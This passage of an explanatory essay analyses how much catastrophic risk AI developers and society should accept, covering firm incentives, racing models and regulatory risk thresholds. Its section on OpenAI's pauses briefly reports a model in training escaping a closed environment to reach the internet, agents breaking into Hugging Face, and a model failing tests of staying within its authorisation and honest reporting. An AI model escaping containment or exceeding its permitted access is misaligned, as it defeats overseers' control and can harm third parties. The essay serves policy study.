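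Caution can also apply to the size of the population. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), starts from the case in Jones's deployment model where AI brings infinite consumption and halves mortality, which gives a cut-off of about 30%. If AI also raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the cut-off rises to 52%. If each additional person also counts for less than the one before, the cut-off is 36% with a logarithmic curve and 8% with a steeper one. The 8% is close to Jones's 7.1% for infinite consumption without longer lives, since extra people add almost nothing under the steeper curve. Strictly, this method reduces the value of additional people rather than putting extra weight on bad outcomes, and the figures come from one person's unreviewed code.

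The people who would benefit most from deploying AI may object to caution on their behalf. A patient dying of an untreatable disease might gladly accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse, and a cautious planner imposes the healthy person's attitude on both. This objection is a good reason to stay close to expected value for ordinary losses, as is the fact that such losses tend to average out over many decisions. Giving the bad outcome some extra weight is easier to defend when that outcome is extinction, because it can't average out and nobody can opt out of the risk.

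### Whose attitudes count in practice

At present the decision depends mostly on the risk attitudes of the people who run AI companies. If a founder has r(p) = √p and the public has r(p) = p², the founder's cut-off for the example release is 2% and the public's is 0.5%, even if they agree about the probabilities and stakes. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones said that if the entrepreneurs who design AI are very tolerant of risk, they may take gambles that the average person would not. He offered no data on whether they are.

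Founders' public statements are weak evidence of their attitudes to risk. SIEPR quotes Sam Altman telling a technology conference in June 2015 that AI would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He had just funded the venture that became OpenAI. Someone who builds AI despite believing this might enjoy risk, expect enormous benefits, or think the danger will be greater if others build it. To compare founders' risk attitudes with the public's, researchers would have to offer both groups gambles with the same probabilities and payoffs. Even then, people who take risks with money might not accept a risk of mass death.

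Surveys about AI catastrophe, including the one in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, mostly measure how likely people think it is, not how much risk they would accept. Someone who puts the probability at 50% and someone who puts it at 1% may both think that even 0.1% would be too much.

An experiment unrelated to AI gives more direct evidence of what risks people would accept. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) describes sessions in 1998 and 2009 in which subjects were offered a reward for taking a pill from a pile that contained one deadly pill. Some refused however large the pile was. Expected utility cannot explain this, because anyone who values the reward at all should accept once the risk is small enough. Even under a very cautious utility function in the paper, the reward is worth a 1 in 10 billion risk of death. The refusals resemble maximin,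 but people who would refuse the pill presumably still cross the road for trivial reasons. They may have been rejecting the idea of selling their life rather than applying a general attitude to risk.

No good survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what probability of an AI catastrophe people would accept in return for stated benefits. A useful survey would specify how many people might die, who would receive the benefits and whether waiting could make the system safer. It would vary the probability between respondents, since few people can judge the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 in the abstract. It would also let respondents refuse any risk.

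## Why a firm accepts more risk than its society would

A company's managers could share the public's attitude to risk and its estimate of every probability, and still release a system that the public would reject. They could do so because the company keeps part of the gain but cannot lose more than it is worth, however much harm it causes.

### The firm's cut-off risk

Society's cut-off for the example release is 1%, its gain divided by the sum of its gain and its loss. The same formula applies to a firm that cares only about its own expected profit, but with smaller stakes. The firm gains G if the release goes well and loses its entire worth, W, in a catastrophe, so its cut-off is G / (G + W). A firm that keeps a tenth of the $1 trillion benefit, or $0.1 trillion, and is worth $1 trillion has a cut-off of 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. At a 5% risk, the firm would expect to gain $45 billion while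 society as a whole would expect to lose $4 trillion.

Firms accept too much of some kinds of risk and too little of others. A firm that pays for all the damage but keeps only a tenth of the benefit turns down releases that society would want. The next table varies only the damage and assumes that courts make the firm pay in full until its money runs out.

| Total damage | Firm's cut-off | Society's cut-off |
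| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.1 trillion | 50% | 91% |
| $1 trillion | 9% | 50% |
| $10 trillion | 9% | 9% |
| $99 trillion | 9% | 1% |
| $1,000 trillion | 9% | 0.1% |

The firm's cut-off stops falling once the damage reaches $1 trillion, because the firm has nothing more to lose. Society's cut-off keeps falling, and above $10 trillion the firm accepts more risk than society would.

The firm's cut-off depends only on the ratio of G to W, so a company doesn't become more careful just by growing. If a release could add 10% to a firm's value, the cut-off is 9% whether the firm is worth $1 billion or $1 trillion. A struggling developer worth $10 billion with a chance to gain $100 billion would accept a risk of up to 91%.

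### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could order. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 accident as a $30,000 one. A power company with $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and spend too little on making it safe.

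The shortfall in safety spending can be large even when the release is worthwhile. Suppose the example release starts with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and every $5 billion of safety work halves that risk. A catastrophe would leave society $100 trillion worse off than a success, so society would want the firm to spend about $36 billion, which would lower the risk to 0.007%. The firm has only $1.1 trillion at stake, so it would stop after spending about $3 billion and leave a risk of 0.66%, about 90 times higher.

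Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. In this example the firm would still take too little care, because proper care costs $36 billion and it would do better to spend $3 billion and bear an expected loss of about $7 billion.

Another remedy is to make sure firms have more to lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considered allowing only firms with enough assets or insurance to take part in a dangerous activity, but warned that this may also exclude some firms that should take part. The firm in the example would have to be worth $9.9 trillion for its cut-off to be 1%. Nvidia, the world's most valuable company in October 2026, was worth about $5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*.

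### What Anthropic could pay

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 provides real figures to compare with the theory. The company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to the blogger thezvi's reading of its October prospectus. It expected another $79.4 billion from the share offering (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*) and raised $26 billion more privately (The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026)). The total is about $237 billion, not counting what the company has earned and spent since June.

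That is enough to pay for a very bad accident. It is more than twice the $100 billion in financial loss that Saeri and colleagues used as one threshold for a catastrophe. At $10 million per death, it would cover about 23,700 deaths, but only 2.4% of the bill for a million deaths and 0.24% of the $99 trillion in the example release.

Victims might not get all of it, either. Anthropic has $6.2 billion of debt and has committed to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic shares open for trading at $111.50*. If the company failed after a disaster, its lenders and suppliers would probably claim part of the same money. Anthropic also concedes in its filing that victims could not count on insurers to make up the difference.

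The company's market value is much larger, at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $2 trillion when trading opened. Shareholders could lose this value, so it better measures how strongly the prospect of disaster deters the company. With a G of $0.1 trillion, these values give a cut-off of about 5% to 6%. But victims could not collect the $2 trillion, because most of it reflects future profits that a catastrophe would wipe out.

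### When a rival would release anyway

So far the firm has had no competitors. Suppose that if it holds back, a rival will release an equally dangerous system with probability q, and the firm will then lose M, or $0.2 trillion, of its value to the rival. Suppose also that a catastrophe would destroy the firm whoever caused it, and that a second release would add no further risk. The firm's cut-off becomes

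(G + q × M) / (G + q × M + (1 − q) × W)

The highest risk of catastrophe the firm should accept is 9% if the rival would certainly hold back, 29% if the rival has a 50% chance of going ahead, and 74% if that chance is 90%. If the rival is certain to go ahead, the firm should release at any risk short of certain catastrophe, because holding back would mean giving up its market without making anyone safer.

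This result depends on the disaster destroying the firm no matter which company caused it. Extinction would do that, and so perhaps would a disaster that led governments to shut down the whole industry. If only the company that caused the harm has to pay, holding back protects the firm's $1 trillion, and the cut-off when q is 90% falls from 74% to 22%. Liability can therefore weaken the pressure to race, but mainly for disasters that courts and competitors would survive.

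Two firms can each correctly believe that their own restraint would achieve little, yet together create a danger that neither would create alone. That belief can also be self-fulfilling, since a firm that releases early because it expects its rival to do so gives the rival the same reason to hurry.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far such a race can lower safety. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity e is 0 if the team doesn't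 mind who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e / μ. In return, it bears an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

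s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both lower s. A higher μ raises it, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ equal to 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

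| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader takes big risks if the runner-up is close behind, which is usually the case with five teams. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the risks. Adding teams usually raises the danger, but in this case it lowers the danger if skill matters enough, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

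These percentages are not forecasts, because the model's teams choose their safety level only once and no court or customer punishes a careless one. But the model shows that a dangerous race doesn't require judgment-proof teams, since these teams cut safety even though they would lose everything they value in a disaster.

Today's AI companies are probably closest to the last column, since they publish test results and compare themselves with each other. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it said the model had beaten the most powerful version of Anthropic's Fable on a test of professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Secrecy as a remedy would have a serious drawback, though, because it can stop teams from building the trust they need to agree on a slower pace, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

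### The most optimistic developer moves first

Developers who care only about the public good can still release too much when each decides alone. Suppose the true risk of the example release is 2%, so that society should refuse it, and five developers each make an independent estimate. All of them would release only below 1%, but each has a 20% chance of underestimating the risk by that much. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

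1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

With ten developers it is 89%. The developer with the lowest estimate makes the decision, and the lowest of several estimates is likely to be too low. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

If a release required a majority of the five developers to agree, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 6%. Requiring all five to agree would lower it further, but then the most pessimistic developer could block a safe system. A developer acting alone can partly correct for the problem by asking why better-informed rivals have held back. This works only if it knows they held back because of the risk and not because their product wasn't ready.

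Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their estimates are not independent. That makes it less likely that one developer is far more optimistic than the rest, but more likely that they all make the same mistake.

### What holds companies back

Founders and staff would die in an extinction like everyone else. In the model of personal risk with γ equal to 2, someone who already consumes 100 times the typical amount would accept only about a 0.13% risk of death to consume ten times more. Wanting to consume more therefore can't explain why a rich founder would accept a 1% risk of extinction.

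Employees who are afraid can leave, but this may not make the company more careful. If the most worried people tend to resign, those who remain will be more optimistic on average. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Some worried employees stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, puts the chance of AI killing humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, and still works there.

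Reputation is a stronger restraint for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. The loss of reputation is already counted in W, so it cannot raise the penalty above the company's worth. AI companies also share much of their reputation. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, even if its own models were not to blame (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Part of the damage from one developer's carelessness therefore falls on its rivals, even careful ones.

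Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that safety sells, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). This argument is persuasive for faults that customers notice, such as an AI agent that deletes the wrong files. A customer has much less reason to pay for a lower chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

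Anthropic has some freedom to put safety first because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less for this reason. The founders also hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi, so outside shareholders cannot easily force them to hurry. A separate trust is meant to elect most of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. These arrangements allow the company to give up profit but do not require it to, and they make the founders' attitude to risk more important.

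### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not take enough precautions. It also said that AI might speed up its research so much that its models' abilities grow faster than its safety measures. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that safety might fall behind.

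Such warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, because companies list every conceivable danger to protect themselves from lawsuits. The company's description of its business is more informative. In a September draft of the prospectus, which Reuters saw, Anthropic said that new models drive customer use and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. It called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said this work has to compete with computing power and staff for limited funds. The theory predicts this, because most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to other people and so never appears in the company's revenue.

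The draft gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had said separately that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in one sample week in July. That figure leaves out salaries, and the week may not be typical, so it cannot show whether the company spends too little. In the final filing, Anthropic told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that rivals may not adopt similar precautions (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

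### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI has stopped work on its most advanced models twice. In August 2026, it paused training for two weeks after finding safety risks in its forthcoming Astra model (Miranda, 2026, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*). It paused again in September after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed.

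OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out, and they found weaknesses in almost every service they examined. It resumed training on 1 October but now keeps its most capable models off the internet while they train (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, said they had not checked OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they found (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

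The pauses show that OpenAI will slow down somewhat when it finds a specific fault it can repair. They are little evidence of whether it would accept a lasting loss. Customers could still use its existing models during the pauses, and OpenAI had its own reasons to prevent another escape. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a second incident would have harmed the company itself.

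Shelving a finished product looks more costly. In late September, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in reporting its work to users. Business customers care about both faults, so a purely profit-seeking company might have made the same decision.

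OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's listing. The delay lasted less than two months. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new model reached the critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own ratings and was the company's first public model at the high level for speeding up AI development. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and filters to compensate. The timing fits competitive pressure, but it also fits the company having fixed the faults by then.

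Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026 on safety grounds, and called even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". Despite postponing the listing, the company was raising money privately by November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wrote that if developers spent an extra year or two on safety research before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a rival developer, backed the call. OpenAI representatives said they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google.

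Investors seemed to expect restraint to be expensive. The Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $600 billion in value on 14 and 15 September. It recovered after other news and after Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay and another six days after that. These releases don't show Anthropic sacrificing anything, though they don't contradict the essay, which concerned the most advanced systems.

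Critics suspect the companies gain from the call to slow down. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the largest developers are trying to win over investors and keep smaller rivals out. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, objected that the companies were writing their own auditing standards instead of asking for more government oversight. Both motives are plausible, but a developer that sincerely feared a race would also ask its competitors to slow down with it.

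As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic offers to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but to slow development only if the whole industry does. In the racing model, these terms make sense for a developer that prefers a slow race to a fast one but still fears losing. They also mean that one rival's refusal could keep the whole industry from slowing down.

Amodei went further on the day of the listing, promising that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. The day before, about 80 researchers, executives and academics had publicly called the company reckless. His promise does not mention rivals, but it also sets no test that a model must pass and leaves Anthropic to judge when it is confident enough. Keeping the promise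 would become costly if Anthropic held back a model that its customers wanted while a competitor sold them a similar one. By the time of the listing, neither company had done that for long.

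## Numerical limits on risk, from nuclear power to AI

AI companies have promised to hold back dangerous systems, but they largely decide for themselves how much danger is too much. In older industries, regulators have set numerical limits on risk. A risk threshold is a limit that combines the probability of a harm with its severity, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people.

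### The Farmer curve and the US safety goals

In the 1960s, the British nuclear safety expert Frank Farmer argued that regulators should consider the whole range of possible accidents, not only the worst credible one, because smaller accidents are much more likely. He drew a curve that gives the highest acceptable frequency for accidents of each size. If one accident has twice the consequences of another, its frequency limit is about half as high, or lower.

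When the permitted frequency of an accident is inversely proportional to its death toll, every point on the curve has the same expected harm. For example, 10 deaths once in 1,000 years and 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years both average 0.01 deaths a year. A steeper curve is stricter about large accidents than their expected harm alone would justify.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) turned to numerical goals after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its *Task V.A* called for a general approach to acceptable risk and to trade-offs between safety and cost. This work led to the NRC's *Policy Statement on Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (1983).

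The NRC has two quantitative objectives. For an average person near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of a cancer death from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, the limit for prompt deaths from reactor accidents is 1 in 2 million a year.

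These objectives limit the risk to an average person, so they are no stricter for a plant near a city than for one near a village. If the first objective were applied to human extinction, it would allow a 1 in 2 million chance each year, even though extinction would kill everyone at once.

The NRC took account of nuclear power's benefits by comparing it with coal, its main competitor at the time, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). In 1998, the NRC's commissioners warned staff that too many quantitative guidelines would make the policy overly prescriptive (NRC, 1999), and the NRC regards the objectives as goals rather than limits.

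### One in a billion per flight hour

The recommended limit for aircraft is much lower. The US Federal Aviation Administration advises in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) that any failure likely to kill two or more people should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

The number comes from rough estimates. When British regulators were certifying Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and limited each to a hundredth of the total, or 1 in a billion per flight hour.

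This calculation accounts for the benefits of flying only indirectly, because it started from an accident rate that the public already tolerated. A risk limit for all of AI would similarly have to be divided among companies and releases, and the number of releases is as uncertain as the number of ways Concorde could fail.

The FAA does not accept the calculation alone as proof of safety. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a low calculated probability is not enough. Designers must also assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic.

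### The tolerable region in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, makes the role of benefits explicit. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, divides risks into three regions. For members of the public, the guideline boundaries are:

| Region | Yearly risk of death per person | Role of benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Cannot justify the risk, except in rare cases |
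| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Can justify the risk if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Regulators usually ask for nothing more |

The upper boundary for workers is 1 in 1,000. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), HSE's guidance on nuclear power compared the risks of nuclear power with other risks that society bears in return for benefits.

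Under the British legal standard of "as low as reasonably practicable", courts excuse a company from a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avoid (HSE). Suppose a safety measure halves a yearly 1-in-10,000 risk of a million deaths. It would save an expected 50 lives a year, worth $500 million at $10 million each. If the measure cost $600 million a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British rule would probably still require it because the cost is only slightly more than the benefit.

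HSE finds that its upper limits rarely matter in practice, because most industries are far safer. About 1 in 21,000 construction workers were killed on the job in 1999–2000. Public concern can also outweigh the numerical risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres even though the historical risk of death was low.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the yearly chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000. This limit comes from a political judgement about one place, Canvey Island, near London. After discussion in Parliament, ministers had decided that the risk from the island's chemical and fuel plants was just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE is now updating its guidance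 but does not intend to change the principles behind these regions (HSE, 2025).

### Risks people tolerate and risks they accept

In a 1969 article in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risks from accident statistics. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with a rough money value of each activity's benefits. For similar benefits, people seemed to tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power. The risk they tolerated also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, which would mean tolerating about 1,000 times the risk from a technology with ten times the benefit.

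The gap is much smaller in Britain, where the limit for the public is only ten times stricter than the limit for workers. The risk from an AI release is clearly involuntary for most people, so either comparison supports a stricter limit than for a dangerous job.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues objected that people do not necessarily accept the risks they live with, because they may not know about a danger or may have no safer choice. In a 1978 study, the researchers asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, and saw little connection between an activity's current risk and its benefits. However, the level of risk they considered acceptable was higher for activities with greater benefits.

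Seventy-six members of one organisation cannot represent the public, but the objection does not depend on their answers. It applies strongly to AI, where people have had little chance to refuse. Widespread use of today's systems shows that people find them useful, but it does not show that they have accepted a chance of catastrophe.

### Risk thresholds for AI

A company could use a risk threshold directly by estimating the risk of a release and adding precautions until the estimate was within the limit. Koessler and colleagues also suggest softer versions, in which an estimate above the limit obliges the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run further tests.

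The indirect method uses the risk threshold to set a capability threshold, a limit on what a system can do before it needs stronger safeguards. Suppose society will accept a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that terrorists use an AI system to kill a million people. Suppose also that ten groups a year would try, and that a group which succeeds in making a weapon has a 1% chance of killing that many. The system reaches the limit when it raises each group's chance of making the weapon by 0.1 percentage points:

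10 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1/10,000

If safeguards kept nine of the ten groups from using the system, it could raise the remaining group's chance by one percentage point without exceeding the limit. Testers can then look for the level of skill at which a system would give this much help, which is easier than estimating the whole risk for every release.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. A company that sets its limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The same limit can apply to both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that companies spend safety money where it reduces risk the most. Regulators can also leave companies free to find better precautions instead of prescribing ones that may soon be out of date.

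They worry most that risk estimates for AI are unreliable. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. To partly address this, they suggest having different assessors estimate separate steps on the path to harm, so that no assessor can steer the final figure. Another problem is that AI, like electricity, has countless uses, so a regulator has to decide which harms the developer is responsible for. People also disagree about how to value lives, future generations and the environment, although companies already settle such questions implicitly whenever they release a system.

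For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, with risk thresholds informing decisions but not determining them. This is a sensible response to poor estimates, but it weakens the protection against motivated reasoning. They would let a company keep a capability threshold that appears too lax if the benefits are large or the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate, and a company under competitive pressure could easily persuade itself that either condition holds.

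They do not propose a number, but they explain that before choosing one, a regulator must first define which harms, places and period the limit covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, although the new limit looks about three times as lax.

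Where AI worsens an existing danger, they usually prefer a limit on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. They warn against counting rivals' expected future systems as part of the existing danger, because each company could then use the others' expected recklessness to justify its own.

The regulator must then weigh harms against benefits, decide how much weight to give the cost of precautions, and choose a margin for error. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin for more serious and irreversible harms. Shipping regulators have tried to calculate the benefits by using airline revenue to estimate how much benefit society expects for each death in aviation, then applying the same ratio to ships. This method would work poorly for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in a developer's revenue. Koessler and colleagues think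 regulators should ideally set the limits, since companies do not bear most of the harm.

In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI developers to calculate the probability that people would lose control of a very powerful system, but he set no limit on that probability. He named it the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project. Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been above about three in a million. At today's population, Compton's limit would allow about 25,000 expected deaths.

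### From a chemical plant to a million deaths

HSE's limit for industrial sites can serve as a starting point for a limit on AI. If the accident kills exactly 50 people, a 1-in-5,000 chance each year means 0.01 expected deaths a year. Keeping that figure for a catastrophe that kills a million people gives

0.01 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million a year

Under this limit, a million deaths together count as no worse than a million separate deaths. Dutch nuclear regulators are stricter about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators allow a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N² for an accident that kills 10 × N people, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. A million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50, so the Dutch scaling rule would lower HSE's limit by a factor of 20,000 squared, to 1 in 2 trillion a year.

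HSE warns that its limit applies directly only to major industrial sites. A chemical plant brings far smaller benefits than an AI system used around the world, so society might reasonably tolerate more expected deaths from the AI. The next table shows how the limit for a million-death catastrophe changes as the tolerated number of expected deaths rises. In the last row, everyone in the world is allowed a 1-in-a-million risk of death each year, the upper edge of HSE's "broadly acceptable" region.

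| Tolerable expected deaths a year | Proportional limit | With extra aversion to large accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 million |
| 8,300 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 2.4 million |

The strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of about 17 billion. Existing regulators also disagree widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels.

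The example release can meet one type of limit and far exceed another. If its loss consists of 9.9 million deaths and there is one such release a year, each person's annual risk of death is about 1 in 83,000, which is within HSE's tolerable region. But the 1% chance of that loss is almost 10 million times what HSE's limit for industrial sites would allow for an accident of that size. A limit on each person's risk is therefore not enough for AI. Under the loosest limit in the table, each person's risk counts as negligible, yet a catastrophe that kills a million people could happen about once every 120 years.

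### Can anyone measure such small risks?

The main objection to all these limits is that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to apply them. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, people would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

Nuclear regulators once faced a similar gap. A 1992 HSE document, which ONR publishes, recalls that the designers of Britain's first nuclear stations had no method for calculating the risk of plant failure. They built very robust equipment and added several layers of protection. Over the following decades, engineers learned to estimate rare accidents from the failure rates of individual parts. If the main pumps that supply a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 attempts, the chance that both fail is

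1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million a year

That equals the British target for large releases of radioactive material. The document says that such estimates are "far from exact", but that searching systematically for ways a plant could fail is still valuable.

The calculation works only if the two failures are independent. If 1% of pump failures also disabled the shutdown system, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, about 1,000 times higher. This is a serious problem for AI, because a system able to evade one safeguard may be able to evade the others. Developers also lack decades of data on standard parts, and new models can behave differently from those already studied.

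Four nuclear reactors, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, have had large radioactive releases in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. These reactors were not built to the British target, so the record doesn't refute British estimates, but it does show how far an industry can fall short of what its best designers aim for. The nuclear comparison therefore supports starting to measure AI risk now, but not trusting a calculated risk of 1 in 10 million.

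A rough estimate can still be useful when it is far from the limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for a catastrophe by 2030, spread over four and a half years, imply that each person's yearly risk of death from all AI systems together is at least 1 in 56,000 if progress is slow and 1 in 4,500 if it is rapid. The slow-progress risk falls in HSE's tolerable region, where companies would have to keep reducing it, and the rapid-progress risk is in the unacceptable region. Even if the slow-progress forecast were ten times too high, the risk would still be above the broadly acceptable level.

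Developers can also adopt the rule against single failures before anyone can reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They would show that if any one safeguard failed, whether a filter, a monitoring system or the model's own refusal to help, the others would still prevent a catastrophe.

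## How AI companies and regulators decide that a risk is acceptable

The largest AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds to decide whether to release a model. They don't check whether the chance of a catastrophe is below a limit such as 1%, because nobody can measure that chance well. The companies wrote these rules themselves, and laws in Europe and the United States now require them to have such rules.

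### The steps of a release decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) starts with threat models, which describe who might cause harm and how. For a system that might help someone make a biological weapon, one threat model covers people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, who want to produce a known type of weapon. Another covers a well-funded team that wants a new weapon and, without AI help, would have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

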